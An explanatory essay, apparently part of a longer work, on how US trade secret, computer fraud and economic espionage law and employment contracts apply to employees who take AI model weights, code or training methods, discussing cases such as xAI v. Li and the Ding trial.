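# Trade Secret, Computer Fraud and Economic Espionage Law Against Employees Who Take AI Models

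## What an employee could take from an AI developer, and which laws forbid it

American companies and prosecutors who pursue an employee for taking an AI model rely mainly on three federal statutes and a contract. The statutes are the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), the Economic Espionage Act (EEA) and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The contract is the confidentiality and invention-assignment agreement that employees sign when they join an AI developer (a company that builds and trains models). All three statutes predate ChatGPT. Congress passed the CFAA in the 1980s with computer intruders in mind, and the EEA in 1996 and the DTSA in 2016 to protect business secrets of every sort, from turbine designs to soft drink formulas.

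How well these laws fit depends a good deal on what the employee takes, because much of what goes into making a model, unlike the model itself, is not a file.

### What there is to take

The most obvious target is the model itself. A trained AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called model weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. The research organisation RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), called the weights the crown jewels of a developer's work because they are the product of all its spending on data, computing power and research. The weights are stored as a file, so an employee with access to the servers can copy them to a machine or cloud account outside the company's control, which security specialists call exfiltration.

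The taker would then need hardware to run the file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, argues that stolen weights give "immediate, deployable capability", since whoever holds them can run the model, or adapt it with further training, without doing any research. This is true for a taker who already has the hardware. Running one of the most advanced models takes a cluster of specialised processors, software that loads the weights and feeds them requests, and somebody able to keep all of it working. A rival developer has these things. A lone engineer would have to rent the processors, and might also need the original developer's code if the model's design departs from published ones. Even so, the taker avoids the far larger cost of creating the model, which xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer, Xuechen Li,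 puts at hundreds of millions of dollars or more for an advanced system.

Source code, the text of the programs that train, test and run models, is easier to take than weights. Under RAND's benchmarks, weights stay off laptops even at the second of five security levels, but researchers keep code on their own hard drives and in shared tools. In xAI's case against Li, the company alleges that Li renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from a work laptop to personal storage in July 2025, and resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. To produce anything with stolen code, the taker also needs either weights to run or the data and computing power to train new ones.

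An employee could also take the developer's methods. Training a good model requires many choices about its internal design, the order and settings of each training stage, which data sources to use, how to clean them, in what proportions to mix them, and how much artificial text to add. xAI lists tuning methods, training data and system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives its model) among its trade secrets, along with the weights. Employees can take such methods in design documents, slides, configuration files or chat messages. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the same method often exists in code, in a document and in its developers' heads, so securing one form does not secure the others.

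A recipe is harder to use than a weights file, because somebody still has to gather the data, pay for the computing power and employ engineers to carry out the training. A taker without those resources could sell the recipe to someone who has them. However, a recipe stays useful for longer than a model, since it can improve every later model that its holder trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Anyone who had obtained it before publication would have had an advantage in each model they built.

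According to the same study, the computing power needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 (2^(12/8)) each year. At that rate, someone who obtained a full year of unpublished improvements could match a given model with a little over a third of the computing power. This is only a loose guide to what one company's secrets are worth, because the estimate covers the whole field, including a great deal of openly published work.

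An employee could also take hardware designs, since large developers plan their own data centres and some design their own chips. According to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China*, a jury found that Linwei Ding had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google, and prosecutors said he had told investors it was possible to build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Hardware designs take the most resources to use of anything an employee could take, because they are worth little without a manufacturer for the chips or the money to build a data centre and fill it with them.

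Finally, an employee can leave with ideas held only in memory. Experts at a RAND workshop thought an idea as compact as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through a casual conversation at a party. The workshop's notes also record the value of knowing what does not work, which can spare a rival months of failed experiments. The recipient needs the same data, computing power and engineers as for a written recipe, though the former employee can do some of the engineering. Taking ideas this way creates no download log, and a court cannot order a memory returned.

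### Why a stolen model matters for the concentration of power

Ordinary trade secret theft tends to spread a capability. If an engineer takes a model to a rival, two companies have what one had before, and the first company's shareholders lose the most. The danger is different when a model is well ahead of anything else available and whoever takes it keeps it to themselves or a small group. They would have a capability that others lack, and they could train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer could no longer monitor how that copy is used or shut it off.

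The same concentration can happen without theft. *AI-enabled coups*, an analysis of how a small group could use AI to seize power, notes that a few organisations, each led by a small number of people, already do most of the advanced work. It argues that once AI outdoes human experts at AI research, the leading project could pull far ahead, and its chief executive could demand exclusive access to the newest systems, citing security or productivity. This forecast concerns systems more capable than those in the cases against Li and Ding, but it bears directly on the law because the person with the most dangerous access may be someone the company does not want to sue.

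### Civil and criminal law

An employee who takes a model can face both a civil and a criminal case for the same act of copying. The injured company starts a civil case by filing a complaint with a court (U.S. Courts, *Civil Cases*). It has to prove its claim by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that the claim is more likely true than not (University of Texas, *Differences between Civil and Criminal Trials*). A defendant who loses has to pay money or obey a court order, for example to stop using the secret. Only the government can start a criminal case, though the company can ask it to. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. U.S. Courts' *Criminal Cases* lists prison, a fine paid to the government, and restitution paid to the victim as possible sentences. More than 90 percent of federal criminal defendants plead guilty before any trial.

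### The three statutes and the contract

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Trade Secrets Law in the United States* (2023) describes the act as operating in parallel with the state laws that owners had mostly relied on until then. Those state laws remain in force.

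The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing trade secrets a federal crime. Section 1832 covers theft intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically and carries up to 10 years in prison. Section 1831 covers theft by a person who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government or a body tied to one, and it carries up to 15 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024).

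Congress created the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 by substantially rewriting a narrow 1984 law, and meant it to punish people who break into computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023) recounts the story that President Reagan began asking about the danger after watching *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager accidentally gains access to the computer that controls the American nuclear arsenal. The Act applies to anyone who accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access", and it allows both prosecutions and private suits. It is awkward to apply to employees because their employer has usually given them a password.

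The employment contract adds duties that the statutes do not contain. xAI, for example, makes every employee sign an Employee Confidential Information and Invention Assignment Agreement. It requires employees to keep company information secret during and after the job and to return all company material when they leave. The "invention assignment" gives the employer ownership of what the employee creates at work. Breaking such an agreement is a civil matter and is not in itself a crime.

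Patents and copyright play a smaller part. A patent is stronger than a trade secret in one respect, because it binds even a competitor who makes the same discovery independently. But the applicant has to publish the invention, and the protection typically ends after about 20 years, while a trade secret can last as long as its owner keeps it. Few developers would publish a training recipe on those terms, and the Supreme Court has narrowed the range of software that qualifies for a patent. Copyright protects the wording of source code but not the method behind it. Whether it covers weights is unsettled, because copyright requires a human author and an automated process sets the weights. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies now sue over trade secrets because other protection is scarce and competition for engineers is fierce.

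### Three insiders

An insider here is anyone whose job gives them access to the developer's systems or secrets, from a new engineer to the chief executive. Three hypothetical insiders serve as test cases. All have signed an agreement like xAI's and work for an American developer whose best model is unreleased.

**The engineer** maintains the servers that run the model, which requires access to the weights. After accepting an offer from a rival, the engineer copies the weights file to a private cloud account, resigns a week later and tells nobody about the copy. The laws seem best suited to this case, though the CFAA will be harder to apply because the engineer used a valid password and did no hacking.

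**The researcher** has spent three years working out how to train the model and leaves for the same rival. The researcher returns the laptop without copying or deleting anything, but remembers nearly everything, including which experiments failed. Some of that knowledge is general skill, or know-how, that any employee may take to the next job, and some is the old employer's training method. The Congressional Research Service reports that, in the Justice Department's view, memorising a secret can count as stealing it. The department adds that the Economic Espionage Act does not apply to people who use skills they developed lawfully, and warns prosecutors to expect the defence that "great minds think alike".

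**The executive** runs the company. The executive cites security as the reason to restrict the unreleased model to a few loyal staff, then has them use it for private ends, such as trading on a personal account, digging up damaging material on critics and planning a political campaign. The weights never leave the company's servers, and no outsider learns the recipe. The executive also decides who has permission to use the model and whether the company sues.

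## When model weights and training methods count as trade secrets

Federal trade secret law can be used against an engineer who copies a weights file, or a researcher who leaves with a training method in memory, only if a court accepts that what they took is a trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) and the Economic Espionage Act (EEA) share one definition of the term. If the information falls outside that definition, the company has no claim under the DTSA and prosecutors cannot charge a completed theft under the EEA.

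### The statutory definition

The definition is section 1839(3) of title 18, part of the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) for trade secret law. Information is a trade secret if:

- it is business, scientific, technical or engineering information of any type and in any form;
- its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret;
- it has "independent economic value, actual or potential", that comes from its secrecy; and
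- other people who could profit from it do not generally know it, and could not readily find it out "through proper means".

The requirement about the type of information excludes almost nothing. The U.S. Department of Justice called the definition "very broad" in its *Criminal Resource Manual*. The definition covers methods, codes, formulas and compilations, including intangible information that nobody has written down. Billions of weights, a single training setting and a remembered list of failed experiments all meet this requirement, so disputes are about the other three.

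In 2016, Congress changed the test for secrecy from whether "the public" knows the information to whether someone who could make money from it does. For an AI developer, that means rival developers and their engineers. A training trick that engineers at every large developer already use is not a secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it.

The statute explains "proper means" by listing improper ones: theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or getting someone else to break one. Reverse engineering (studying a product to learn how it works) and independent derivation are both lawful, so the owner has no claim against a rival that works out the secret on its own.

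### Why weights are the easy case

Closed weights, which the developer keeps on its own servers while customers send requests to the model, fit this definition very well. Their secrecy is worth money because, if the file were public, customers could run the model on rented hardware without paying the developer, and rivals could build on it.

Nobody outside the company can readily obtain the weights file by proper means. A rival can study the model's answers and perhaps train an imitation on them, but this does not give it the original file. Two developers who train separately would not arrive at the same weights, because the result depends on the exact data, the order in which the model sees it, and the random values it starts from. A rival with an identical file can therefore hardly argue that it developed the model independently.

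A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download no longer has a trade secret in them, even if the licence forbids some uses. The training data, code and training method can stay secret if the developer has not released them.

It is harder to tell whether leaked weights are still a trade secret. Suppose an employee posts closed weights on a file-sharing site. If the company has the file taken down within an hour and three people have copies, it can still argue that rivals do not generally know the information. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, cites *United States v. Liew* for the point that prosecutors need not "prove a negative" by showing that nobody ever disclosed the secret. If thousands of people have the file and rivals are already running the model, the weights are no longer a trade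 secret, even though they became public through theft.

Between those extremes, the company could argue that downloading a file known to be stolen is not a proper way to obtain it. That argument seems good against the first few downloaders and weaker as copies spread. The employee who posted the file remains liable even if it later spreads, because the weights were secret when they posted it.

### Why techniques are harder

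A hyperparameter is a setting that engineers choose before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Whether a particular learning rate can be a trade secret depends mostly on how much time and money someone else would need to find it. If a competent engineer could find the same rate with an afternoon of small test runs, it is readily ascertainable. If the right rate only becomes clear at full scale, where each failed run costs millions of dollars, knowing it would save a rival a lot of money. Even then, the best rate for one model may be wrong for another with a different design or different data, which reduces its value to anyone else.

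Developers have a stronger case when they claim a whole training recipe. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, a compilation of public information can be a trade secret if someone has combined it in a novel way. A recipe of forty techniques, all from published papers, might qualify because of the order, the settings and the proportions of data. This rule is probably the most useful part of the definition for AI developers, since so much of their work builds on open research. But a defendant can reply that the new employer uses only a few of the published parts, not the combination.

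Negative results, meaning knowledge of what does not work, also fit the statute's definition of a trade secret. The definition does not distinguish between successes and failures, and the time a rival would save is enough to give negative results value. This protection is hard to apply to an individual researcher, because a court that forbade the researcher to use a negative result would in effect be telling the researcher to repeat a failed experiment. A rival that avoids a failed approach also leaves very little evidence of having done so.

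Unlike model weights, a technique can also lose its protection if a rival finds the same one and publishes it. Suppose the researcher's employer keeps a training method secret for a year, and then another developer discovers it independently and describes it in a paper. The other developer has done nothing wrong. The method is now generally known, so trade secret law no longer stops anyone, including the researcher, from using it. An employee who took the method during that year would still be liable, because it was a secret then. If the paper leaves out the settings or the data mixture, those details can remain secret.

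### Where know-how begins

Because the researcher took no files, the main question is which memories belong to the employer. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, memorised facts can be trade secrets, but "personal skills, talents, or abilities" developed on the job cannot. The Justice Department draws the same line.

The exact proportions of code, books and artificial text in the training data, and the step at which the team lowered the learning rate, are clear examples of facts that can be trade secrets. Quickly noticing from a graph that a training run is going wrong is a skill, and the researcher keeps it even though the employer paid for the failed runs from which the researcher learned it.

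Specific numbers probably belong to the employer and general hunches to the researcher, but a lot of valuable knowledge falls in between, and who owns it is uncertain. After three years, the researcher may strongly suspect that a certain type of data causes trouble late in training. That suspicion comes from particular confidential experiments, but any experienced person might have reached the same view. The model jury instruction includes no test for separating the employer's secrets from general experience.

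Companies define trade secrets in their own favour. In its complaint against Li, xAI claims trade secret protection even for "know-how". Such a claim doesn't establish that the information is a trade secret, and judges have been wary of treating ordinary hiring as theft. Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI for the second time, reasoning that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

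### What counts as reasonable measures

Secrecy in fact is not enough. The owner must also have made an effort to keep the information secret, and the statute does not list what that effort should include. xAI's complaint gives a good idea of what a company offers as proof. It describes:

- security training for all employees, with a further course and a test for those who handle sensitive data;
- background checks on employees and contractors who may see company data;
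- a dedicated security team and a written security policy;
- encrypted disks and regular software updates on work devices;
- two outside benchmarks, a federal security standard called NIST 800-171 and an audit known as SOC 2; and
- confidentiality agreements, plus a certificate in which departing employees confirm that they have returned everything.

xAI also describes Li's access as "restricted and controlled". Yet by its own account, Li's job gave access to components across the whole of its technology, and none of these measures stopped the copying. A defence lawyer could ask how reasonable they were. The company's best answer is that the law asks for reasonable measures and not perfect ones. Every theft case involves security that failed, and if failure were proof of carelessness, no owner could ever win.

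To help persuade a court that it protected its weights, a developer can keep the file on a few servers, limit access to the engineers who need it, and log every attempt to read or copy it. The logs are evidence that the company took secrecy seriously, and they can later help show who copied what. Techniques are harder to guard because researchers have to talk about them. They discuss results in meetings, paste settings into chat and read each other's code, and a company that stopped all this would slow its own research.

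Lax security therefore weakens a trade secret claim as well as making the model easier to steal. If a company lets every employee download the weights to a laptop, keeps no log and never tells anyone that the file is confidential, an engineer it sues for taking the weights will argue that it never treated them as a secret. If the jury agrees, the trade secret claim fails. Prosecutors would have to overcome the same argument beyond a reasonable doubt. The company might still have a claim under the employment contract, which can cover confidential information that isn't a trade secret.

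A developer can pass this test in court and still have its weights stolen in an afternoon. Most of xAI's list is training, paperwork and general computer security, and an engineer with legitimate access could get past nearly all of it.

### How precisely the owner must identify its secret

A company that sues also has to say what its secret is. This matters most during discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand documents from the other. A company with a vague claim could read through its rival's files and claim whatever looked familiar as its secret. The rival also needs to know what it is accused of taking. But the company has a reason to hold back, because a precise description would show a competitor which information is valuable.

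California requires a company suing under the state's trade secret act to identify the secret "with reasonable particularity" before it begins discovery about the secret, under section 2019.210 (FindLaw, *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure*). The law firm Fish & Richardson, in its *IP Law Essentials*, traces the rule to *Diodes*, a case in which the court wanted a description clear enough to show the defendant at least the boundaries of the secret. The legislature made the rule a statute in 1984.

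The DTSA has no such rule, and in August 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that judges may not apply California's rule to throw out federal claims early. The case involved two DNA-sequencing companies, Quintara and Ruifeng, whose business relationship ended in 2019. Quintara alleged that Ruifeng had locked it out of its office, taken its equipment and hired its employees. Quintara sued only under the DTSA, and its list of secrets included entries as broad as "marketing plan" and "computer software code".

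The trial judge ordered Quintara to set out each secret element by element, the way a patent defines an invention. Quintara filed a longer description under seal, but the judge thought most of it was still too vague and struck nine of the eleven secrets. Quintara took one of the remaining two to trial and lost.

In *Quintara Biosciences, Inc. v. Ruifeng Biztech, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anthony Johnstone wrote for the appeals court that the trial court abused its discretion by striking the nine secrets. A company suing under the DTSA must describe its secret with "sufficient particularity" to separate it from what skilled people in the trade already know, and it cannot rely on "catchall" phrases. Whether it has met that standard is a question of fact, which usually belongs at trial or at summary judgment, where a judge rules without a trial because the evidence leaves no genuine dispute. Until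 then, the two sides are supposed to refine the description through repeated requests and answers.

Patently-O's *Quintara Clarifies — and Complicates — Trade Secret Identification Under the DTSA* (2025) accepts that federal law does not require a company to identify its secret up front. But it criticises letting a jury decide whether the description is precise enough, because that leaves courts and companies unsure how to manage these cases. The concern is fair for defendants, who may spend a year in litigation before learning exactly what they are accused of. Under Johnstone's approach, though, judges can still limit early discovery to the question of what the secret is, and they can exclude details that the company adds too late.

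The decision does not settle whether California's rule binds federal courts when a company adds a state trade secret claim to its federal one. A company can avoid the question by leaving out the state trade secret claim. xAI's suit against Li, filed 16 days after the decision, has a federal trade secret claim and several state claims, but none under California's trade secret act.

Weights are also easy to identify specifically. The developer can name the file, the model and the date, and can give a digital fingerprint (a short code computed from the file's contents) that would match any exact copy. For a technique, the developer would have to set out the steps, their order and their settings, and explain how they differ from the published literature. "Our tuning methods" would not be enough. xAI's description of what Li took as "cutting-edge AI technologies" with features superior to ChatGPT's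 may be specific enough for an opening complaint, but it would not be specific enough to carry the case to a verdict.

### The dispute over Google's documents

The criminal trial of Linwei Ding in January 2026 tested several of these requirements on AI documents. The disputed technology was largely how Google connects its processors into supercomputers for training models such as Gemini. The documents did not include a model's weights, so the case is a better guide to techniques than to weights. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), Ding's lawyer, Lora Krsulich, told the jury that the 105 documents at issue met none of the legal requirements for a trade secret.

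She disputed secrecy by arguing that Google had already published much of the technology in its own patents. This argument can work for anything a patent describes, but not for details the patents leave out. Google's particular combination of published parts could also still qualify as a compilation trade secret.

She also argued that Google had put "Confidential" labels on some documents that should not have had them, including a picture of a cartoon. This is a sensible argument against any large company, since a label that employees see on everything gives them little idea of what is actually secret. Prosecutors had strong evidence on the other side. They said Ding got around Google's internal monitoring system by pasting text and diagrams into a notes app on a work laptop and exporting them from there.

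On value, Krsulich compared each document to one piece of a complex puzzle and said that the value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent on infrastructure. This has some merit, because the statute requires value that comes from secrecy, not from spending. However, the relevant person under the statute is one who *can* obtain value from the information, such as a well-funded competitor. Potential value also counts, and a document doesn't have to be useful by itself. Ding had told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products, which made it harder to argue that the knowledge was worth little. The same defence would be weaker still for weights, because a weights file already contains the result of the spending.

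The jury convicted Ding of espionage and trade secret theft. In August 2026 the judge threw out the espionage convictions for reasons unrelated to secrecy but upheld the trade secret convictions, as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

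### When the law requires disclosure

Trade secret law gives developers a reason to disclose as little as possible, but some newer laws require them to publish information about their models. California's A.B. 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, any cleaning or processing, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

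xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect. In the complaint, which Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes, it argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", which follows the wording of the federal definition closely. If the datasets are trade secrets, xAI argued, then forcing it to reveal them takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It also argued that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and is too vague.

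In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training data law while the case continues. The property argument failed because xAI was not specific enough about its own datasets, much the same problem as with Quintara's list. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI wrote about AI companies in general and did not allege that its datasets were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. It also conceded that many companies' datasets overlap. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes Bernal as accepting that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on the First Amendment, but he could suspend the law only if a win was likely.

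To show that the law would expose a trade secret, xAI has to describe the secret, and doing so in a public court file could reveal it. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because courts can accept such descriptions under seal, as the trial court did with Quintara's.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision as of 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The district court case is on hold, and developers still have to publish their summaries. California's lawyers argue that the law only asks for general descriptions and that xAI still has not named a specific secret it would have to give up. xAI replies that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect.

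Which side is right depends on how much detail the state can demand. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data, and a rival could probably learn little from that. A rival could learn more from a list of named datasets with their sizes and dates. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

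LawAI, a research group, notes that if the court accepts xAI's First Amendment arguments, the ruling would also call into question California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage safety risks. Legal experts interviewed for Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* have a similar concern. Without such laws, outsiders would know even less about an unreleased model like the one the executive controls, and the company would have no duty to tell them.

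## What the employment contract adds: confidentiality, ownership of inventions and return of files

An AI developer that fails to prove that a training method was a trade secret may still have a claim under its employee's contract. California, where many leading developers are based, limits such contracts more than most states do. Those limits help a departing researcher who remembers a method far more than an engineer who copies a file.

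### The terms of xAI's agreement

xAI's complaint against Xuechen Li quotes much of the agreement that Li signed on joining the company in February 2024. The agreement defines "Confidential Information" as "any and all confidential knowledge, data or information" belonging to xAI. Its examples include source code, trade secrets, ideas, techniques and know-how, and it also covers any other non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage.

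The agreement covers more information than the statutory definition of a trade secret, and its coverage does not depend on how well xAI protected that information. A learning rate that a competent engineer could find in an afternoon is probably not a trade secret, but an employee who passes it on may still break the agreement.

The duty of confidentiality applies "during and after" the job and has no end date. Employees may not use, disclose or publish the information unless their work requires it or an officer of xAI expressly authorises it. The exception for an officer's authorisation is sensible in an ordinary company, but it would let an executive like the one in the third test case approve a use that the clause otherwise forbids.

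Employees who leave xAI must return everything that contains confidential information, including notes, devices and copies. If any of it is on a personal computer or account, they must give xAI a usable copy, so that the company can see what left its systems, and then "permanently delete and expunge" their own. They also agree to give xAI access to their personal systems, "as reasonably requested", so that it can check the deletion.

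That check is the weakest part of the agreement, because it depends on the suspected employee's cooperation. The company can inspect only the accounts it knows about, and xAI alleges that Li withheld the password to the relevant one. A laptop search might not reveal an encrypted copy of the weights on a server the employee had rented under another name.

xAI can also require departing employees to sign a termination certificate, which states that they have complied with the agreement, searched diligently for company material and returned all of it. This looks like routine paperwork, but it worsens the position of anyone who has kept a copy. An employee who says nothing has broken a contract, while one who signs has also made a false written statement. xAI sued Li for fraud on that basis, arguing that the certificate persuaded it to let Li go without further investigation. As security, the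 certificate did nothing. xAI found the copying ten days later, in a routine review of its logs.

Finally, employees agree that any actual or threatened breach would cause xAI "immediate and irreparable injury", and that xAI may seek an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) without posting a bond. Normally, a company that wants an injunction before trial has to show that money could not repair the harm. It also has to post a bond, which is money to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. The employee's advance consent helps the company, but the judge still decides whether the harm is irreparable and whether to require a bond.

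A court can also use the broad definition in an injunction. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used the agreement's definition in her *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) to set out what Li could not use or pass on. Anyone who disobeys such an order risks punishment for contempt of court, which is more serious than a breach of contract.

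The engineer who copied the weights to a private cloud account would have a very weak defense under these terms. The weights are confidential, the copy served no work purpose, and keeping it after resigning breaches the duties to return and delete it. The company also doesn't have to argue over whether its security was reasonable.

The contract binds only the people who signed it. If an engineer gives a model file to a rival, or to a friend who rents a computing cluster, the company has no contract with the recipient and has to rely on trade secret law. Employers can win large sums on a contract, as Google did in its arbitration against Anthony Levandowski, a former engineer on its self-driving cars, but hardly any employee could repay the cost of an advanced model.

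### Owning an invention and keeping it secret

People often confuse what the assignment and confidentiality clauses do in an agreement like xAI's. The assignment clause determines who owns an invention, and therefore who can patent it, license it or sue others for using it, while the confidentiality clause determines who may disclose or use information, whoever owns it.

Confidentiality and ownership are separate issues. If a developer patents a training method and publishes it, the researcher who invented it can discuss it with anyone, but the researcher's new employer needs a licence to use it. If a chip supplier shows the developer its designs in confidence, the developer's employees may have to keep the designs secret even though their company doesn't own them. xAI's agreement makes the two issues easy to confuse because it lists "Inventions" as one kind of Confidential Information.

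Ownership is rarely in doubt when an employee takes weights. xAI's complaint against Li doesn't quote the assignment clause, presumably because nobody disputes whose files they were. The clause is more likely to matter when the employee takes a technique, since only the owner of a trade secret can sue under the DTSA.

Under U.S. patent law, an employee's invention belongs to the employee unless the employee expressly grants the rights to the employer. The Supreme Court explained in *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche* (2011) that this has been the rule since 1790. In that case, the exact wording of the grant decided who owned a valuable medical test. Copyright in code that an employee writes as part of the job, by contrast, belongs to the employer from the start.

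Mark Holodniy joined Stanford as a research fellow around 1988 and signed a form in which he "agree[d] to assign" his inventions to the university. His supervisor then arranged for him to visit Cetus, a California company, to learn a technique for copying DNA. To get in, he signed a visitor's agreement stating that he "will assign and do[es] hereby assign" to Cetus whatever he invented as a result of his access. Over nine months, he and Cetus employees devised a way to measure HIV in a patient's blood. Stanford obtained three patents on the procedure, and Roche bought Cetus's rights. In 2005, Stanford sued Roche for infringement.

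Stanford lost in the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases. The court held that "agree to assign" was only a promise to transfer the rights later, while "do hereby assign" transferred them as soon as the invention existed, without Holodniy having to sign anything more. That made Roche a co-owner, even though Holodniy had signed Stanford's form first.

The Supreme Court expressly declined to rule on the wording, although it is often credited with this rule. It decided only that the Bayh-Dole Act, a 1980 law on federally funded inventions, did not automatically give Stanford the rights. Davis Wright Tremaine (2011), a law firm, pointed out that three justices thought a later case could still challenge the Federal Circuit's approach. If both of Holodniy's documents had counted only as promises, Stanford would have won because its document was earlier.

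A careful AI developer therefore uses the words "hereby assign" in its employment contracts. Suppose a researcher, at home one Sunday, works out a better way to train models and then signs it over to a rival. If the employer's contract covers the idea and uses "hereby assign", the researcher has no rights left to transfer. If it uses "agree to assign" instead, a rival that didn't know about the earlier promise might get the patent rights, and the employer would be left to sue the researcher for breaking that promise.

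### Ideas from home and ideas after leaving

Whether the contract covers the Sunday idea depends on state law. Under section 2870 of California's Labor Code, an assignment clause cannot take an invention that an employee develops entirely in their own time and without the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets. The exceptions are inventions that relate to the employer's business or its "actual or demonstrably anticipated research or development", and inventions that result from work the employee did for the employer.

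Those exceptions remove most of the protection for an AI researcher. A better training method relates to the employer's business even if the researcher devised it on a personal laptop during a holiday. A developer that also designs chips and works on robotics and drug discovery could plausibly claim inventions in all those fields. The researcher would still own an unrelated invention, such as a new bicycle lock.

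The law treats inventions made after the job ends differently. In *Whitewater West Industries v. Alleshouse* (2020), Judge Taranto wrote the Federal Circuit's decision in a dispute over artificial surfing rides. Richard Alleshouse had worked for Wave Loch under a contract that gave the company any invention "suggested by" his work or "in any way connected to" its business. The clause had no time limit and covered inventions he made after leaving.

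Alleshouse's last day at Wave Loch was 3 August 2012. The next day he began a notebook of product ideas for a company he was starting with a partner, and in October they filed the applications that led to three patents. Whitewater, which had taken over Wave Loch's rights, sued for the patents and won at trial.

The appeals court reversed the judgment. It held the clause void under section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code, which strikes down contracts that restrain people from practising a lawful profession. Taranto reasoned that anyone in Alleshouse's position would have specialised knowledge of water rides apart from any secrets, and that the same industry was the obvious place to look for work. Under the clause, Wave Loch would have owned a wide range of his later inventions forever. A new employer would have lost the benefit of those inventions and could have been sued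 for infringement. Three earlier federal decisions in California had rejected clauses that claimed inventions for only one year after departure.

The decision doesn't protect a researcher who builds a supposedly new method on the old employer's secret results, because both sides accepted that Alleshouse had the ideas after he left and used no confidential information. Taranto was also predicting how the California Supreme Court would rule, since no California appeals court had decided the point.

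Whitewater also warned that dishonest employees would save their best ideas until after they left. Taranto answered that employers have other tools, such as requiring staff to disclose what they invent during employment, which section 2871 of the Labor Code allows. I think Whitewater had the stronger practical argument, at least for AI. A training idea may need no equipment and leave no record until the researcher writes it down, so an employer would find it very hard to prove that the idea came a week before the researcher left rather than a week after.

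### Non-competes and "inevitable disclosure"

A non-compete clause is the simplest way to stop a researcher from using secrets at a rival, because it bars the researcher from working there, usually for a year or two. Section 16600 makes such clauses void in California. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), which Taranto relied on, the state's Supreme Court refused to make an exception even for narrow and reasonable restraints. Section 16600.5, in force since January 2024, extends the rule to contracts that workers signed in other states. It also lets workers sue an employer that tries to enforce a void clause.

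Employers have tried to get the same result without a non-compete. FindLaw explains that under the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", a court assumes that someone who knows trade secrets and takes a similar job with a direct competitor will use or reveal them. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted this reasoning and kept a PepsiCo manager from taking a job at Quaker for some months.

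California's Court of Appeal rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Whyte, a senior sales executive at the lock maker Schlage, had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete. According to WilmerHale's *Narrowing of Trade Secret Protection under California Law*, he attended key meetings at Schlage after accepting a job with one of its main competitors. The court accepted that Whyte knew trade secrets but found that Schlage had not proved actual or threatened misuse. Applying the doctrine would have given Schlage, after the fact, a non-compete that Whyte had never agreed to.

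A California employer can still ask a court to stop "threatened misappropriation", and it may use some of the same evidence. But it needs evidence of more than the employee's knowledge, such as a lie about the new job or a refusal to return files. A 2020 appeal ruling confirmed that knowing a former employer's secret is not in itself misappropriation (Mann-O'Halloran and Miller, 2020, *As A Reminder That California Has Rejected The Doctrine Of Inevitable Disclosure*).

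### Other states and the federal position

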